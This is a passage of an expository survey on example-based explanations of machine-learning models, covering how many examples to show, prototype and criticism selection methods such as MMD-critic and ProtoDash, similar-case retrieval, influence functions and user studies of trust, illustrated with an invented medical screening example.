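The argument for showing only a few examples is that every example takes attention, and people learn less from each one than from the one before. If both are true, at some point the next example isn't worth the attention it takes, and the designer should stop there.

Suppose that k examples give a gain of 1 − 0.7^k, where 0 means learning nothing about the model and 1 means learning everything. The k-th example then adds 0.3 × 0.7^(k−1). The numbers here are invented, but the gain has a natural interpretation as a probability. If 30% of cases show some behaviour of the model, 1 − 0.7^k is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen cases shows it.

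| Examples | Added by the last one | Total gain | Gain minus cost, at 0.05 each | Gain minus cost, at 0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.657 | 0.507 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.760 | 0.560 | **0.360** |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.832 | 0.5819 | 0.332 |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.882 | **0.5824** | 0.282 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.918 | 0.568 | 0.218 |

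With a penalty of 0.05 per example, the best number of examples is six. With a penalty of 0.10, it is four, and above 0.30 it would be zero.

A designer who shows one example too many or too few loses little. At the lower cost of 0.05 per example, the sixth example adds 0.0504, so five examples are practically as good as six, and four or seven are only slightly worse. Getting the cost badly wrong is more serious. If a designer assumes a cost of 0.05 and shows six examples to a doctor whose real cost is 0.10, the doctor's net gain is 0.282 instead of 0.360.

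### What another example costs

The evidence on the first premise is mostly indirect. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length of explanations, but they used sets of two, five or ten lines of rules rather than examples. Participants used the rules to work out or check the recommendations of an invented system, which recommended meals or medicines to aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

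Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. The trend was similar for meals and medicines, but it remained statistically significant in only one of the two after a correction for the number of tests. People also rated longer rule sets as harder to use. Accuracy did not clearly change.

We can't safely conclude that ten cases are as easy to learn from as two. People can scan a set of rules for the one that applies and skip the rest, but they have to read a case to learn anything from it. Participants were also told to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would show up mainly as extra time. A doctor with only two minutes would have to leave cases unread instead. Only 128 of the 300 people recruited for the two experiments on length remained in the analysis, largely because the others failed the practice questions. Some of those others may have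 been the people whom long explanations confuse most.

Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds, while each extra line added about one. If patient records have a similar effect, two records full of unfamiliar measurements could take more attention than six simple ones.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, or "seven plus or minus two". This doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation should have about seven examples, because an item in Miller's sense is a chunk, a group of details that a person treats as one unit. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

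Most people take in a photograph of a husky as one chunk, while a patient's record may be dozens. Even the short records in the screening example have four entries each (age, marker, weight loss and the model's output), so two patients make eight items for somebody who takes in each entry separately. Karolczak and Stefanowski similarly contrast an image, which people recognise as a whole, with a table row of 500 columns, which they have to read value by value. They say that such a row quickly exceeds the limit of 7 ± 2, but they didn't test this.

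Training also affects how many items a person has to keep in mind. An experienced doctor may see "elderly, losing weight, raised marker" as one familiar pattern, while a hospital manager sees three separate facts. Miller's limit concerns what people have to remember. A doctor who can look back at the records on her screen is more likely to run out of time than memory. For these reasons, we can't use the rule to decide how many examples to show.

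Karolczak and Stefanowski want to reduce the load by grouping features into concepts. For example, a home of at least 250 square metres, no more than 2 km from the centre and built in 2020 or later would become a "luxury property". This may help, but in the experiments with aliens, people took longer when the rules defined a recurring condition once and then referred to it by name than when each line spelled the condition out. The difference was about 13 seconds in the medical setting and 8 seconds with the meals. A name can save effort only after the reader has learned what it means, and a doctor who sees six examples has little time to learn it.

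### What another example teaches

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the effect of the number of examples, using a neural network that classifies photographs. Such a network contains many feature maps, parts that each respond to a particular pattern, such as stripes or a kind of object. Participants saw reference images to which one feature map responded strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would also produce a strong response. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

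One experiment, with 23 participants, compared one reference image with nine. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time with a single photograph and 65% of the time with a single synthetic image, which an algorithm had generated to produce the strongest possible response in the model. According to the paper, nine images "tend to improve performance", especially when they are photographs.

This fits the second premise. With one photograph, people scored 23 percentage points above guessing. That left 27 points to a perfect score, so the other eight photographs could add at most 3.4 points each on average. But comparing one photograph with nine doesn't show how many it takes before more add little. Three might have worked nearly as well as nine, or people might have needed all nine.

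The task was also much easier than a doctor's. The new photographs all produced either a very strong or a very weak response, and participants got feedback after each answer. They predicted how one component of a network would respond, rather than making a decision with the network's output. Each example was a photograph, which people can take in at a glance.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Showing two similar reviews beside the one in question raised accuracy by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 11). Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised it by 10 points. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, so the content of the two examples may have contributed very little. Everyone in the examples group saw two examples, so the study didn't test whether one or five would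 have been better.

A newer experiment in the same paper varied the number of features rather than the number of cases. The task was to judge whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. Each explanation listed between one and five of the model's most important internal features. An ideal reasoner would have gained no more information after the third feature. Actual judgements did not improve with one or two features, but improved by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five.

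If people behaved this way, the second premise would fail at the start, since they would learn nothing from the first two features but something from the third. A weaker reader would also benefit from features that an ideal reader finds redundant. However, the judgements came from a large language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass explanations. The result suggests what to test on people, but it is poor evidence of how many features or cases a doctor needs.

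Contrast between examples is another reason to doubt that each one always teaches less than the last. Two records that differ only in the laboratory code reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. SP-LIME's coverage formula cannot represent this, because if the same features have a score in both records, the second adds nothing to coverage, the basis on which the method chooses records. Borowski and colleagues found some support for contrast, as people also tended to do better when they saw images that produced a weak response along with those that produced a strong one.

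In other situations, one example is nearly enough. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new texts from the same collection. An explanation of its decision on a single text showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Readers who saw only the text and its label would have needed many more examples to suspect this, and might never have done so. How much readers learn from the first example depends heavily on whether somebody has marked what matters in it.

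### Too few examples

A small set of examples could teach the doctor something false, but the argument for a best number assumes that it teaches a little and never does harm. Suppose that 80% of flagged patients are over 60 (another invented figure). If the doctor sees three flagged patients chosen at random, there is a 51% chance that all three are over 60. The chance is 26% with six patients and 11% with ten. A doctor whose examples are all over 60 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model flags only older people.

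This calculation shows how often a small sample could lead to a mistake, not how often people make it, which the experiments described above on the number of examples didn't measure either. A cautious doctor may remember that three patients are a small sample. Her medical knowledge could also protect her, or it could make the mistake more likely if she already expects the illness mainly in older people.

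If people do overgeneralise from very small sets, the gain can fall below zero before it rises. The first example might then leave the doctor with worse predictions than no example. Stopping as soon as the next example seems not worth the effort would be a bad rule, because it could leave her with the false lesson. Showing more random cases would help slowly, but showing a younger flagged patient second would correct the mistake with a single example.

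### One number for everybody

Even if both premises hold, the best number of examples depends on the reader, the task and the kind of example. A head of department deciding whether to buy the software might reasonably read 20 cases, since the decision affects thousands of patients. A clinician who sees examples beside every flag has to spend attention on them each time, and may read only one or two. Counterfactual examples need a separate estimate of the best number, because each can show a different change that would alter the output.

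Methods for choosing prototypes often ignore these differences. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that many assign a fixed number of prototypes to each class, so the total grows with the number of classes. With three prototypes per class, there are six cases for two outcomes and 60 for 20 possible diagnoses. Reducing the number can leave some patients poorly represented, because a class that contains very different patients needs several prototypes.

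In 2026, Karolczak and Stefanowski wrote that researchers still need to measure this trade-off in human-subject studies, including how the size of an explanation affects task performance and response time. They hope for a counterpart to Miller's rule for tabular data. A single number seems unlikely because records and readers vary so much, but even a curve for one kind of record would be useful.

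To measure how learning depends on the number of cases, an experiment would have to assign people at random to see different numbers of them, say 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, all chosen by the same method. A forward-simulation test would measure what each group had learned. Running the experiment with and without a time limit would help to separate the effect of time from that of memory, especially if some participants could look back at the cases and others couldn't. The procedure that Vasconcelos and colleagues used to measure how much people value explanations could also measure how much effort people are willing to spend on one more case.

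## Choosing typical cases and exceptions

A doctor who will read only four records depends heavily on how they were chosen. SP-LIME chooses cases that together show as many important features as possible. Other methods try to choose a few patients so that everyone in the data resembles at least one of them. These methods differ in how they measure resemblance and how they handle the patients who are left out.

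### Covering every case

Suppose five ill patients have blood marker readings of 20, 30, 60, 70 and 80, and we compare them only on this marker. The k-medoids method looks for the k patients, called medoids, that minimize the sum of every patient's distance to the nearest medoid. With one medoid, it picks the patient at 60, whose distances to the other four add up to 100 points. The patient at 70 is next best, with 110. With two medoids, it picks the patient at 70 and either the patient at 20 or the one at 30, and the total falls to 30 points.

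A medoid is always a real case, whereas the average reading here is 52, which no patient has. But k-medoids usually handles each class separately, so it can choose an ill patient who looks just like the healthy ones. The user also has to choose the number of medoids for each class.

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, proposed a method that avoids both problems. It draws a ball of the same radius around every prototype, and a prototype covers the cases inside its ball. The best set of prototypes has the lowest value of

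cases left uncovered + coverings of cases from another class + λ × number of prototypes,

where λ is the price of one more prototype. Like SP-LIME, their preferred algorithm adds one case at a time. A candidate's gain is the number of cases of its class that it newly covers, minus the number of cases from other classes in its ball, minus λ. The algorithm takes the candidate with the largest gain, and stops when no gain is positive.

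If the example also includes a healthy patient at 40 and the radius is 15 points, the algorithm first picks the ill patient at 70, because the ball around her contains three ill patients and nobody healthy. The balls around 20 and 30 each contain both remaining ill patients, but the ball around 30 also contains the healthy patient. The algorithm therefore picks the patient at 20 and stops.

The penalty λ for each added prototype could represent the reader's limited attention, but Bien and Tibshirani generally set it to 1 divided by the number of cases, which is so small that it only breaks ties. They tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The set that classified new images best had 3,372 prototypes, far more than anyone would look at. Every prototype added after the first 458 covered only itself, and a penalty above 1 would have excluded all of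 these.

The algorithm adds the most useful prototypes first, so a person can still use such a set by reading from the start and stopping at any point. The first prototype, a "1", covered 986 of the 1,005 images of that digit. The two digits were about equally common, but the whole set contained seven "1"s and 493 "0"s because people write zeros in many more ways.

### Matching the data

Once every patient has a prototype nearby, a covering method does not add more where patients are most numerous. Kim and colleagues' method, MMD-critic, instead looks for prototypes that are distributed like the data. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which falls towards zero as the cases move apart. A kernel that equals 1 for identical readings and halves with every 10 points of difference is easier to calculate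 by hand. With this kernel, the patients at 70 and 80 have a similarity of 1/2, and those at 70 and 30 have 1/16.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of cases differ. For n cases x and m prototypes z, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Each term is an average similarity. The first is measured among the cases themselves, so it stays the same whichever prototypes the method picks. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble the data, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble one another.

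The patient at 70 has similarities of 1/32, 1/16, 1/2, 1 and 1/2 to the five patients, including herself, with a mean of 0.4188. The mean over all pairs of patients is 0.3663. If she is the only prototype, the squared discrepancy is 0.3663 − 2 × 0.4188 + 1, or about 0.529. The table gives the results for all five patients.

| Marker reading | Mean similarity to all five | MMD² as the only prototype | MMD² as a second prototype, beside 70 |
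|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.322 | 0.723 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 0.344 | 0.679 | **0.135** |
| 60 | 0.388 | 0.591 | 0.310 |
| 70 | 0.419 | **0.529** | – |
| 80 | 0.359 | 0.648 | 0.338 |

MMD-critic is greedy, so at each step it adds the case that lowers the discrepancy most. It starts with the patient at 70, while k-medoids chose the one at 60. The two low readings pull the medoid towards them because distance keeps growing as cases move apart. MMD-critic uses similarity, which falls almost to zero for distant cases, so those two patients have little influence on its first choice. The patients at 60 and 80 are poor choices for the second prototype because they are too similar to the one at 70, so the method adds the patient at 30.

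Kim and colleagues showed that the greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME if the kernel meets certain conditions. The guarantee applies to a score J, which equals the first term of the formula minus MMD² and is zero for an empty set. One condition is that the similarity between two different cases is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. For n = 5 patients the limit is 1/162, which the example exceeds by a wide margin. For 10,000 patients it is about one trillionth.

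With similarities that small, no case could stand for another. Any set containing fewer than half the cases would have a negative J, which is worse than showing nothing. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a doctor who will see three prototypes. The method's results on the postal digits are a better argument for it. When Kim and colleagues classified new images by their nearest prototype, MMD-critic did about as well as or better than k-medoids and the method of Bien and Tibshirani, and its first few prototypes reduced the error especially fast.

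### Finding the exceptions

MMD-critic chooses criticisms with the witness function, which compares how well the data and the prototypes represent a given case:

f(x) = mean similarity of x to the data − mean similarity of x to the prototypes.

A large positive value means the prototypes underrepresent cases like x, and a large negative value means they overrepresent them. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) had already used this function to find where a statistical model misrepresents the data. Kim and colleagues use the prototypes in place of that model.

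If the patient at 70 is the only prototype, the witness function is 0.291 at 20, 0.281 at 30, −0.113 at 60 and −0.141 at 80. The patient at 20 becomes the first criticism. The second choice also depends on a term that favours variety among the criticisms (the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix). The method next picks the patient at 80 instead of the one at 30, who resembles the patient at 20.

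She is an odd exception, since her reading is only 10 points from the prototype's. She qualifies because MMD-critic uses the absolute value of the witness function, so over-representation by the prototypes counts as much as under-representation. A doctor told that the prototypes represent this patient badly would probably look for something unusual in her record and find nothing. Considering only positive values would make more sense for this audience.

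### Giving each prototype a weight

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal importance. The patients at 70 and 30 each count for half, although the first has two close neighbours and the second has one. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the importance vary. Their method chooses prototypes and weights w to maximise

Σ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), with no weight below zero,

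where μⱼ is the mean similarity of prototype j to the data. In the example, ProtoDash picks the same two patients and gives them weights of 0.40 and 0.32. That is a split of 56% to 44%, closer to the real division of three patients to two.

At each step, ProtoDash adds the case whose mean similarity to the data most exceeds its weighted similarity to the current prototypes. This difference is the witness function with weights and without the absolute value. Each new prototype is the case that the current set represents least well, so the boundary between prototypes and criticisms depends partly on when the selection stops. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the examples with the least weight as criticisms. However, a prototype can also have a low weight because it closely resembles another, so a case with a low weight is not necessarily exceptional.

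ProtoDash drops the strict condition on similarities and works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, but its guarantee is weaker and depends on the data. It can also choose cases from one collection to represent another, so a small clinic could search a national archive for records that represent its own patients. *SPOT* gets weights in another way, by minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to be moved, and how far, to match another. Its greedy algorithm keeps the 63% guarantee.

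### Whether typical cases are enough

Prototypes work worst for a class that contains two unlike groups. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) gives the example of a collection of ship photographs with many ferries and few kayaks. The ferries tend to be white, with the sea behind them, while the kayak photographs tend to show paddles, helmets and creeks. The paper also notes that classifiers often mislabel such uncommon members of a class with high confidence. A person who had seen only ferries would not know to check how the classifier labels kayaks.

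Suppose 100 patients have the illness. Eighty are older and have a high marker, and 20 are younger, have a low marker, and have lost a lot of weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any two patients in the same group have a similarity of 0.6 and any two in different groups have a similarity of 0.

| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| One older patient | 0.444 |
| Two older patients | 0.244 |
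| One older, one younger | 0.304 |
| Three older patients | 0.177 |
| Two older, one younger | 0.151 |

MMD-critic would choose two older patients as prototypes before it chose a younger one. With two older patients, the younger group's share of the prototypes is 0%, which is closer to its true share of 20% than the 50% it would have with one of each. Under these assumptions, a group that makes up a share q of the class first gets a prototype when the number of prototypes exceeds 1/(2q). That means three prototypes for a share of 20% and 51 for a share of 1%.

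The doctor learns little from the second older patient, because she has just read a similar record. If the model flags both groups, the two prototypes also give her no reason to expect it to flag any of the 20 younger patients. K-medoids and the method of Bien and Tibshirani would choose a younger patient second, because another older one would cover almost nobody new. ProtoDash chooses patients in the same order as MMD-critic, but it gives the younger patient, chosen third, 17% of the total weight, which is close to the younger group's share of all patients.

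Adding a criticism can include a younger patient earlier. With one older patient as the prototype, the witness function is 0.124 for every younger patient and −0.116 for the other older patients. The first criticism is therefore a younger patient, but only because 0.124 is slightly larger in magnitude. Considering only positive values would again make the choice clear.

Typical cases are therefore not enough when they are typical of the whole class and the doctor sees only one or two. They can be enough if somebody has found the two groups and shows the doctor a typical patient from each. The younger patient is then a prototype of her group, although her record would be a criticism of the class as a whole.

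A criticism chosen this way also differs from a one-off record. If one of the 100 patients resembled nobody else, the witness function for that patient would be only 0.01, so a case must resemble some others to become a criticism. This is useful because a lone strange record may just be a typing error. The distinction isn't always so neat, since Kim and colleagues describe their criticisms of the postal digits as capturing outliers. One of the conference's reviewers complained that they had compared their method only with ways of choosing prototypes, not with existing ways of choosing outliers.

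### The pilot study of prototypes and criticisms

Kim and colleagues also tested whether criticisms help people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Four men each answered 18 test questions after three practice questions. Each question showed the groups in one of four ways: all the photographs (100 per species), prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or randomly chosen photographs. The last three used the same number of photographs.

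| What participants saw | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes alone | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Random photographs | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| All photographs | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

People got better results with a few well-chosen photographs than with hundreds, and in less time. They needed about 20 seconds more per question when criticisms were added to the prototypes, but one participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features within the prototypes.

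The study is far too small to be conclusive, with 72 scored answers and standard deviations larger than most of the differences between conditions. Kim and colleagues called the results with and without criticisms relatively similar and planned a larger study. The number of participants is also unclear, since it is four in the paper but three in their slides. As a conference reviewer pointed out, nobody saw prototypes with randomly chosen criticisms. The improvement, if it is real, may therefore come from showing any extra variety.

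The task also makes the findings less relevant to a doctor who wants to understand software, because participants learned to tell kinds of animal apart and never predicted what a classifier would do. When Hase and Bansal gave people that harder task, called forward simulation, prototypes did not clearly improve their performance.

### Representing the data or the model

The calculations above don't use the model's output, so they would give the same prototypes for an excellent model and a useless one. Selecting from the flagged patients instead of the ill ones helps, but the distance between two records still doesn't reflect how the model uses them. If the model relies on the laboratory code, two records that differ only in that code are very close together, yet the model flags only one of them.

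Kim and colleagues suggested kernels that depend on the model as future work, and later methods measure distance inside the model. This is straightforward for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sends a patient through a series of questions to an endpoint called a leaf. Two patients are close if they reach the same leaf in many trees. If they do so in 30 of 100 trees, for example, their distance can be set at 0.7. Trees that include a question about the laboratory will separate the two nearly identical records.

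*Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) compares three ways of finding medoids with such distances. G-KM picks the same number of medoids for each class. SM-A adds whichever case improves the total fit most, regardless of class, but the user must still choose how many to add. A-PETE stops automatically when the relative improvement becomes too small. This is close to the rule of stopping when another example is no longer worth the attention, although the improvement measures fit to the forest's distances, not what a person learns.

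The layers of a neural network turn each input into lists of numbers, and prototypes can be chosen using the distance between these lists instead of the distance between the inputs. These prototypes represent the model better, but they may be harder to understand. A doctor can see that two patients have similar ages and readings, but not that they fall in the same leaves of a decision tree or have similar numbers in a hidden layer. A prototype that is close to her patient in the model may therefore look arbitrary to her.

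### Predicting when a driving agent will fail

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) used distances of this kind to explain an agent that drives a simulated racing car. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. Vamshi and Yang recorded the numbers that the agent's network computed for each view of the track, along with the action the agent took. They then trained a small second network to group views that led to the same action and separate those that led to different ones. For each action, such as braking or turning left, the prototype was the recorded view nearest the centre of that action's group.

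Unlike the prototypes of MMD-critic, these help to make the decisions. A wrapper around the agent chooses an action according to how similar the current view is to each prototype. The wrapped agent drove as well as the original, with an average reward of 220.9 against 219.6. With cluster centres from a simpler method as prototypes, the reward fell to −1.6, so the wrapped agent's performance depends heavily on the choice of prototypes.

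Two groups of 25 people then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would operate safely in each of 20 scenes. In ten, the car was on the ordinary track and drove safely. In the other ten, it met new types of road and red obstacles, and it failed. One group saw the prototype images, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish as fast as possible and that no explanation was available.

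The groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. For the scenes where the car failed, people who had seen the prototypes were more likely to expect trouble, while the others tended to overestimate safety. This is better evidence than the animal study because many more people took part and they were asked what the system would do. The result fits 2023 work by Kenny and colleagues, which Vamshi and Yang cite as showing that prototypes picked by people help users predict an agent's successes and failures.

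It is still unclear what participants learned from the prototypes. The car failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so a participant who distrusted it around red obstacles because no prototype contained one would have done well without knowing how the car decides to brake. Recognizing unfamiliar scenes is useful, but it would not help anyone predict failures on an ordinary road. The comparison group's text also mentioned millions of simulations, which may have raised that group's confidence. Since nobody saw randomly chosen views, the study can't separate the benefit of choosing good prototypes from the benefit of seeing any pictures.

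Participants also rated how well the prototypes represented each action. For acceleration, the automatic prototypes did about as well as hand-picked ones. For the other actions, participants slightly preferred the hand-picked ones.

### Marking what a case shares with its prototype

A prototype chosen with the model's own distances still doesn't show which of its features matter. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore mark "alike parts", the features that are important to the model for both the patient and her nearest prototype. The basic method has four steps.

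1. Compute an importance score for every feature in the model's prediction for the patient, and again for the prototype.
2. Square the scores and divide each by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. Multiply the patient's share for each feature by the prototype's share.
4. Mark the features whose product is above the average.

Here are invented shares for the 58-year-old patient and the 66-year-old prototype, for a model that relies mainly on the laboratory.

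| | Age | Blood marker | Weight lost | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the patient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share for the prototype | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Marked (average 0.09) | no | no | no | **yes** |

Here the method marks the laboratory code, which is the kind of highlighting that Mann's exemplars need. But a marked feature is similar only in its importance to the two cases, and its values can be quite different. In one example from a diabetes data set, the method marks glucose and age for a 36-year-old with a glucose reading of 102, whose prototype is 51 and has a reading of 125. A doctor could easily take the marks to mean that the two people have similar readings. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so the method can mark a feature that counted towards a flag for one patient and against it for the other.

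Karolczak and Stefanowski also added a term to the algorithms that select prototypes, meant to make the prototypes differ more in which features matter. They tested this on random forests trained on six data sets with 7 to 31 features. They mainly measured the fidelity of a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the forest by giving each new case the label of its nearest prototype. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate agrees with the forest.

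On the diabetes data, the new term raised the fidelity of G-KM from 0.909 to 0.955 when the importance scores came from the Tree SHAP method, but lowered that of A-PETE from 0.903 to 0.864. Fidelity tended to rise over the data sets as a whole, but the trend was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.068). This suggests that prototypes can be more varied without representing the forest less faithfully.

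The surrogate's fidelity is not evidence that people understand the forest better, because the surrogate never uses the marks. Its fidelity would be the same if the software marked features at random. The surrogate also has none of a person's limits on attention. In the screening example, a surrogate with one unflagged patient as its only prototype would score as highly as the person who always answers "not flagged".

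*This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025), an earlier version of the work, claimed in its abstract that the approach improves user comprehension, although its experiments involved no users. The 2026 paper instead describes better comprehension as a hypothesis that still needs studies with people. Such a study could show every doctor the same patient and prototype, mark the alike parts for half of the doctors and random features for the rest, and then ask them all what the model would do if one feature changed.

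## Similar cases shown beside a single prediction

A prototype stands for many patients, so even the best one may differ a good deal from the woman in the doctor's office. Similar cases are chosen for their closeness to her. The doctor may read only one or two of them beside each flag, so the way the software measures closeness matters.

### Three measures of closeness

The simplest measure of similarity is distance on the recorded features. The software puts age and blood marker on comparable scales and returns the record with the smallest overall difference from the current case. This method doesn't use the model, which is also a weakness of prototypes chosen on raw features.

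Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, instead measure distance by what the model responds to. Their method, also called LEAFAGE, finds the nearest training case with the opposite output, collects the closest cases of both classes around it, and fits a weighted sum to the model's labels there. The distance between a past case t and the new case z is then

b(t) = |w·t − w·z| × d(t, z),

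where w holds the fitted weights and d is ordinary distance. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, had already used local feature importance to choose cases. For neural networks, Kenny and Keane built "twin systems", which pair the network with a nearest-neighbour search. One version multiplies each feature the network has extracted by its weight in the classification and compares cases on the products.

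Influence measures how much a training case contributed to the prediction. In principle, a researcher could give the case slightly more weight, train the model again and see how the loss on the new patient changes. (The loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it is high when the model gives the right label a low probability.) Retraining for every case would take far too long, so statisticians use an approximation that dates from the 1970s:

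influence of case i = gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

The gradient g measures how the loss on the new patient responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The gradient gᵢ measures the same for training case i, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss. When the software treats the model's label for the new patient as correct, positive influence means that more weight on case i would increase the model's confidence in that label.

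These measures can give three different answers for the same patient. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and that it uses only the marker. Age is rescaled to units of ten years above 48, and the marker to units of 12 points above 50. The model's score is twice the rescaled marker value, and the model flags anyone who scores above zero. The 58-year-old has a marker of 62, so her score is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of illness. The table compares three ill patients from the training set, with H set to the identity matrix to simplify the arithmetic.

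| Ill patient in the training set | Distance on features | Difference in model score | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 57, marker 60, flagged | **0.19** | 0.33 | 0.03 | **0.17** |
| Age 38, marker 62, flagged | 2.00 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Age 78, marker 38, missed | 2.83 | 4.00 | **0.21** | 0.08 |

The 57-year-old's record is the most similar to that of the 58-year-old patient. The 38-year-old has the same marker as the patient, so the model treats them identically, and LEAFAGE's formula would also put them at distance zero despite the 20 years between them. The 78-year-old hardly resembles the patient, but the model missed her, so giving her more weight in training would push it toward using age, which would also raise the patient's probability.

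Influence often selects cases like this one, because outliers and wrongly labelled cases have large gradients. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for it by dividing influence by the size of the change that the case makes to the whole model:

relative influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / ‖H⁻¹ gᵢ‖.

This ranks cases by how much each could affect the prediction if all were limited to the same small change in the model's parameters. In the table, the division cancels the size of the model's error on each patient, and the 57-year-old comes first again.

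Barshan and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Across these images, influence ranked only 2,704 different training images first, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 17%. Relative influence ranked 8,582 different images first, and the average probability was 93%. In another test, a network had labelled the surname "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names included "Bakai" and "Jugai", Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, while relative influence returned "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov".

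The second list looks like a better explanation, but the team didn't test either list on users. They acknowledge that a data scientist with unreliable data may want to see both. The doctor might also want to know that the model missed a 78-year-old, provided the screen labels her as a missed patient rather than a similar one.

### Cases nearer the boundary

The nearest case may not be the most useful, even with a good measure of closeness. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue that a case gives more convincing support if it lies between the new case and the class boundary, where the model's output changes. Suppose the past records include an ill patient with a marker of 63 and another with a marker of 55. The first is closer to the 58-year-old's 62, but the second supports the flag better, because a reading of 62 is more worrying if someone with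 a lower reading was ill.

Doyle and colleagues ranked cases by "explanation utility" instead of similarity. In examples from two medical tasks, this sometimes selected a case that was not the most similar one. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, showed how to retrieve such cases with less hand-built knowledge of the subject.

The argument depends on risk rising steadily with the marker. The doctor also learns little from it about how often such patients are ill. In the screening example, 86% of flagged patients are healthy, so many healthy people probably have markers around 55. Searching for an ill patient among them finds the best argument for the flag, but a doctor deciding on a biopsy also needs to know what happened to the other patients with similar markers.

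Doyle, in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, partly achieved this by adding text that explains why a case is suitable or which aspects of it are not. For the 58-year-old, the text might include a warning that the similar patient's blood went to a different laboratory. Doyle built a decision-support system for bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, and it went into use for evaluation at Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, during the bronchiolitis season.

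### How neighbours change the view of an error

A convincing case can also persuade people that a wrong prediction is right. Kenny, Ford and colleagues tested this in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), using a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Participants judged whether the network's labels were correct, with or without the nearest training images beside them. Those who saw the images still recognised wrong labels as wrong, but considered them less wrong than the other participants did. The images made no such difference to judgements of correct labels.

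*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. Participants also trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%. The screening model mislabels about 5% of all patients, close to that level, but a doctor who follows up only the patients it flags would find that 86% of the flags are wrong. Her trust could therefore fall much further than the overall error rate suggests.

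Everyone in the 2021 study had read such digits since childhood, so they were all experts of sorts. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, therefore added numerals from Kannada, an Indian language. For each script, 96 native English speakers in the US, the UK and Ireland each judged 21 labels, nine of them wrong, and saw three neighbours with every image. Participants had seen a standard image of each numeral beforehand.

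| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels (5 = strongly agree that the label is correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

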